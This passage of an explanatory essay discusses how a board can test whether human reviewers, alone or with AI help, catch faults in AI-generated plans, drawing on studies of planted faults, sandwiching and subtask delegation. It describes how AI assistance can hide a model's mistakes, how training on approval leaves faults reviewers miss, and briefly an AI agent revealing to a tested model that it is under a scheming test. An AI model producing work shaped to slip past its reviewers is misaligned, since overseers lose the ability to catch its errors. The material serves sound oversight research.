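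The catch rate ranged from 8% on one program to 75% on another, so an average depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses. The catch rate also depends on whether people expect a fault. Participants saw their results after three programs, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" because of the results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests of this kind probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The hospital should tell reviewers that it sometimes plants faults, but not when, and should spread the faults over many months of normal reviews.

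Testers can compare planted faults with real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies record every fault in AI-generated work, how serious it was, what review the work had received, and whether someone found the fault during the review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. A serious fault found after approval reveals a false approval without anyone having to plant a fault. If such faults look nothing like the planted ones, the tester needs a new set to plant. The record can't include faults that nobody finds, which is one reason to plant some as well.

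### Non-experts between an AI model and an answer key

In AI research, tests like these draw heavily on sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research programme. Researchers choose a task that experts can do well and non-experts can't do reliably, along with an AI model that could help. The non-experts use the model to do the task and try to reach an answer they have good reason to trust. Experts take no part until the end, when they score the result. If the non-experts did badly, the researchers change the method and try again. The non-experts represent people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do, and the experts provide a check that real supervisors wouldn't have.

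In the first experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come from some people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. They could beat the model this way without detecting any flaw in its reasoning, and their advantage would shrink as models learned what people already know.

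In their own two studies, Recchia and colleagues told people that the model was right most of the time but not always. Neither of the methods they tested gave an overall advantage. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. But in the other study, searching the web made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A board that tests assisted reviewers should therefore compare them with unassisted reviewers of the same kind and with the AI system's answers alone.

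### Help that hides the model's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, by Sander Lanbo Shi, Miranda Anna Christ and colleagues, makes both comparisons using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and others whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. Three people answered each question without AI help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

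The researchers define two quantities:

- **Opportunity** is the share of questions that the people get right and the model gets wrong. On these questions, listening to the people would correct a mistake.
- **Risk** is the share that the people get wrong and the model gets right. On these, listening to the people would introduce a mistake.

People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. The opportunity (the person was right and the model wrong) was 12.7%, and the risk (the reverse) was 15.5%. Anyone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347 ≈ 21.7%.

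One kind of help was subtask delegation, a revised version of the method that Xu and colleagues had tested. Google's Gemini 3 Flash now answered each subtask several times. If its answers mostly agreed, it filled in the answer as an editable suggestion. Otherwise, it left the subtask to the person. It could also divide unresolved subtasks further, and the person reviewed its final answer.

| Share answered correctly | People alone | With subtask delegation |
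|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 84.9% |

The gain in the first row came entirely from questions that Gemini could already answer, on which people's accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points. The opportunity fell from 13.2% to about 8%, so people corrected far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. On the robot plans, the share of unsafe plans that people judged wrongly rose from 10.3% to 15.1%. A board that looked only at the first row would miss these losses and adopt the method.

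The suggested answers may explain much of this. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly checking its work rather than contributing their own. In one example, people chose the better of two replies to a writer worried about streaming. All three who worked alone chose reply A, which matched the answer key. With delegation, Gemini created one subtask on which reply was more empathetic and another on which was better overall. It filled in B for both, so what looked like two separate pieces of reasoning repeated one opinion. All three people who worked with delegation chose B.

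In another example, Gemini's final answer was correct, but participants saw only its subtasks. The participants had to identify a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people. Each participant started from a different suggested fact and arrived at a different wrong director. Testing the AI system alone would not have revealed this problem, so a board has to test the reviewers with the help they will use.

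The researchers don't claim that the help caused these differences. They ran the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and they can't confirm from their records that people were assigned at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans alone, averaging about 175 plans each, compared with 43 who used delegation and averaged about 45. Practice or a few unusually careful people could therefore explain some of the difference. The fall from 36.2% to 21.8% is stronger evidence of a real problem because it covers all eight sets of questions and many more people, but it isn't a randomised comparison either.

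Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes they caught in their own analysis. They first counted some older answers in the unassisted group. On one set of questions, this gave the group about seven votes per question instead of three, which made people working alone look better than they were. On another set, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers given with delegation, which made delegation look better. A hospital comparing two ways of reviewing should use the same number of reviewers for both and check which answers it has discarded.

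The researchers suggest two changes that future studies could test: asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, and showing them the model's evidence without its conclusion. The first change would require little of the hospital and would leave a record of how often its reviewers change a correct answer after seeing the AI system's.

### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

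All these tests need an answer key. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers what happens without one. It examines a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next AI model is safe. Some of this work is "crisp", meaning that it has clear standards of success, as a mathematical proof does. Other work is "fuzzy", meaning that it lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, are still easy to check. But Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic errors when they judge whether a body of research shows that a new model is safe, which is also a fuzzy task.

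An AI agent's success on checkable tasks doesn't guarantee that it will do well on the others. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the agent trains by predicting the results of existing honesty tests. It could become excellent at this even if those tests don't measure honesty. To find out whether its skill carries over, someone would have to grade its work on the real task, which nobody can do reliably. The same difficulty applies to an overseer that has passed a planted-fault test, because testers can plant only faults they can recognise.

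The faults in an AI system's work may also differ from planted ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't, but planted faults haven't been filtered this way. An AI agent may make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model in the experiment that it is being tested. Finally, there may be no faulty part to find. Ten papers might each give sound but uncertain evidence that a model is safe, and all depend on the same theory of how such models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the model is safe.

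Dividing the work helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of safety research. Experts may still disagree about some pieces, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model.

Their paper makes an argument but reports no new experiments. People sometimes rely on skills carrying over, as when an airline trusts a pilot who has practised an engine failure only in a simulator. This is reasonable when they understand what the skill depends on and have compared the simulator with real flights. Nobody has a similar understanding of reviewers who face work beyond their grasp. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives another reason for caution, since catch rates varied from 8% to 75% even among short programs of the same general type.

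Some tests can narrow the gap:

- **Make the faults progressively harder.** Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers miss 1% of the faults an expert can find in an hour, 4% of those that take a day and 15% of those that take a week. The board should then expect them to miss more than 15% of anything harder.
- **Use hindsight.** Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on research projects that finished after an AI model's training data ends, because the answers are now known. The hospital could use other hospitals' plans whose faults came to light only during the work, provided its reviewers haven't heard what happened.
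- **Have an AI system hide the faults.** It can try many versions and keep those that fool the reviewers, which imitates the effect of training on their approval.

None of these methods covers a fault that never comes to light, or one that only a more capable AI system could produce. An overseer that misses fewer than 1% of the faults people can recognise could therefore still miss any proportion of the faults they can't.

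### Results that should stop the board

The board should decide before the test which results would stop it from relying on the tree, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. Any of these should be enough:

- The tree approves a plan with a planted fault that could kill a patient, and nobody can explain how the fault got through.
- It catches faults in single parts but misses those that arise from several parts together.
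- It rejects faulty plans mostly for reasons unrelated to the fault, or rejects so many sound plans that managers have begun to overrule it.
- Reviewers with AI help catch fewer of the AI system's mistakes than similar reviewers without it, even if their overall accuracy is higher.
- The tree's verdicts are no more accurate than the AI system's own.
- Its miss rate rises with the difficulty of the faults, and the real plan is harder to judge than any plan in the test.
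- A serious fault turns up in a plan that the tree has already approved, and the reviewers had the information they needed to find it.

After any of these results, the board should find the cause, change how the tree works and test it again with new faults, because the reviewers may remember the old ones. Meanwhile, the board can still use the reviewers' objections. If a nurse points out that a battery is too small, someone can check the battery, no matter how many other faults the tree has missed.
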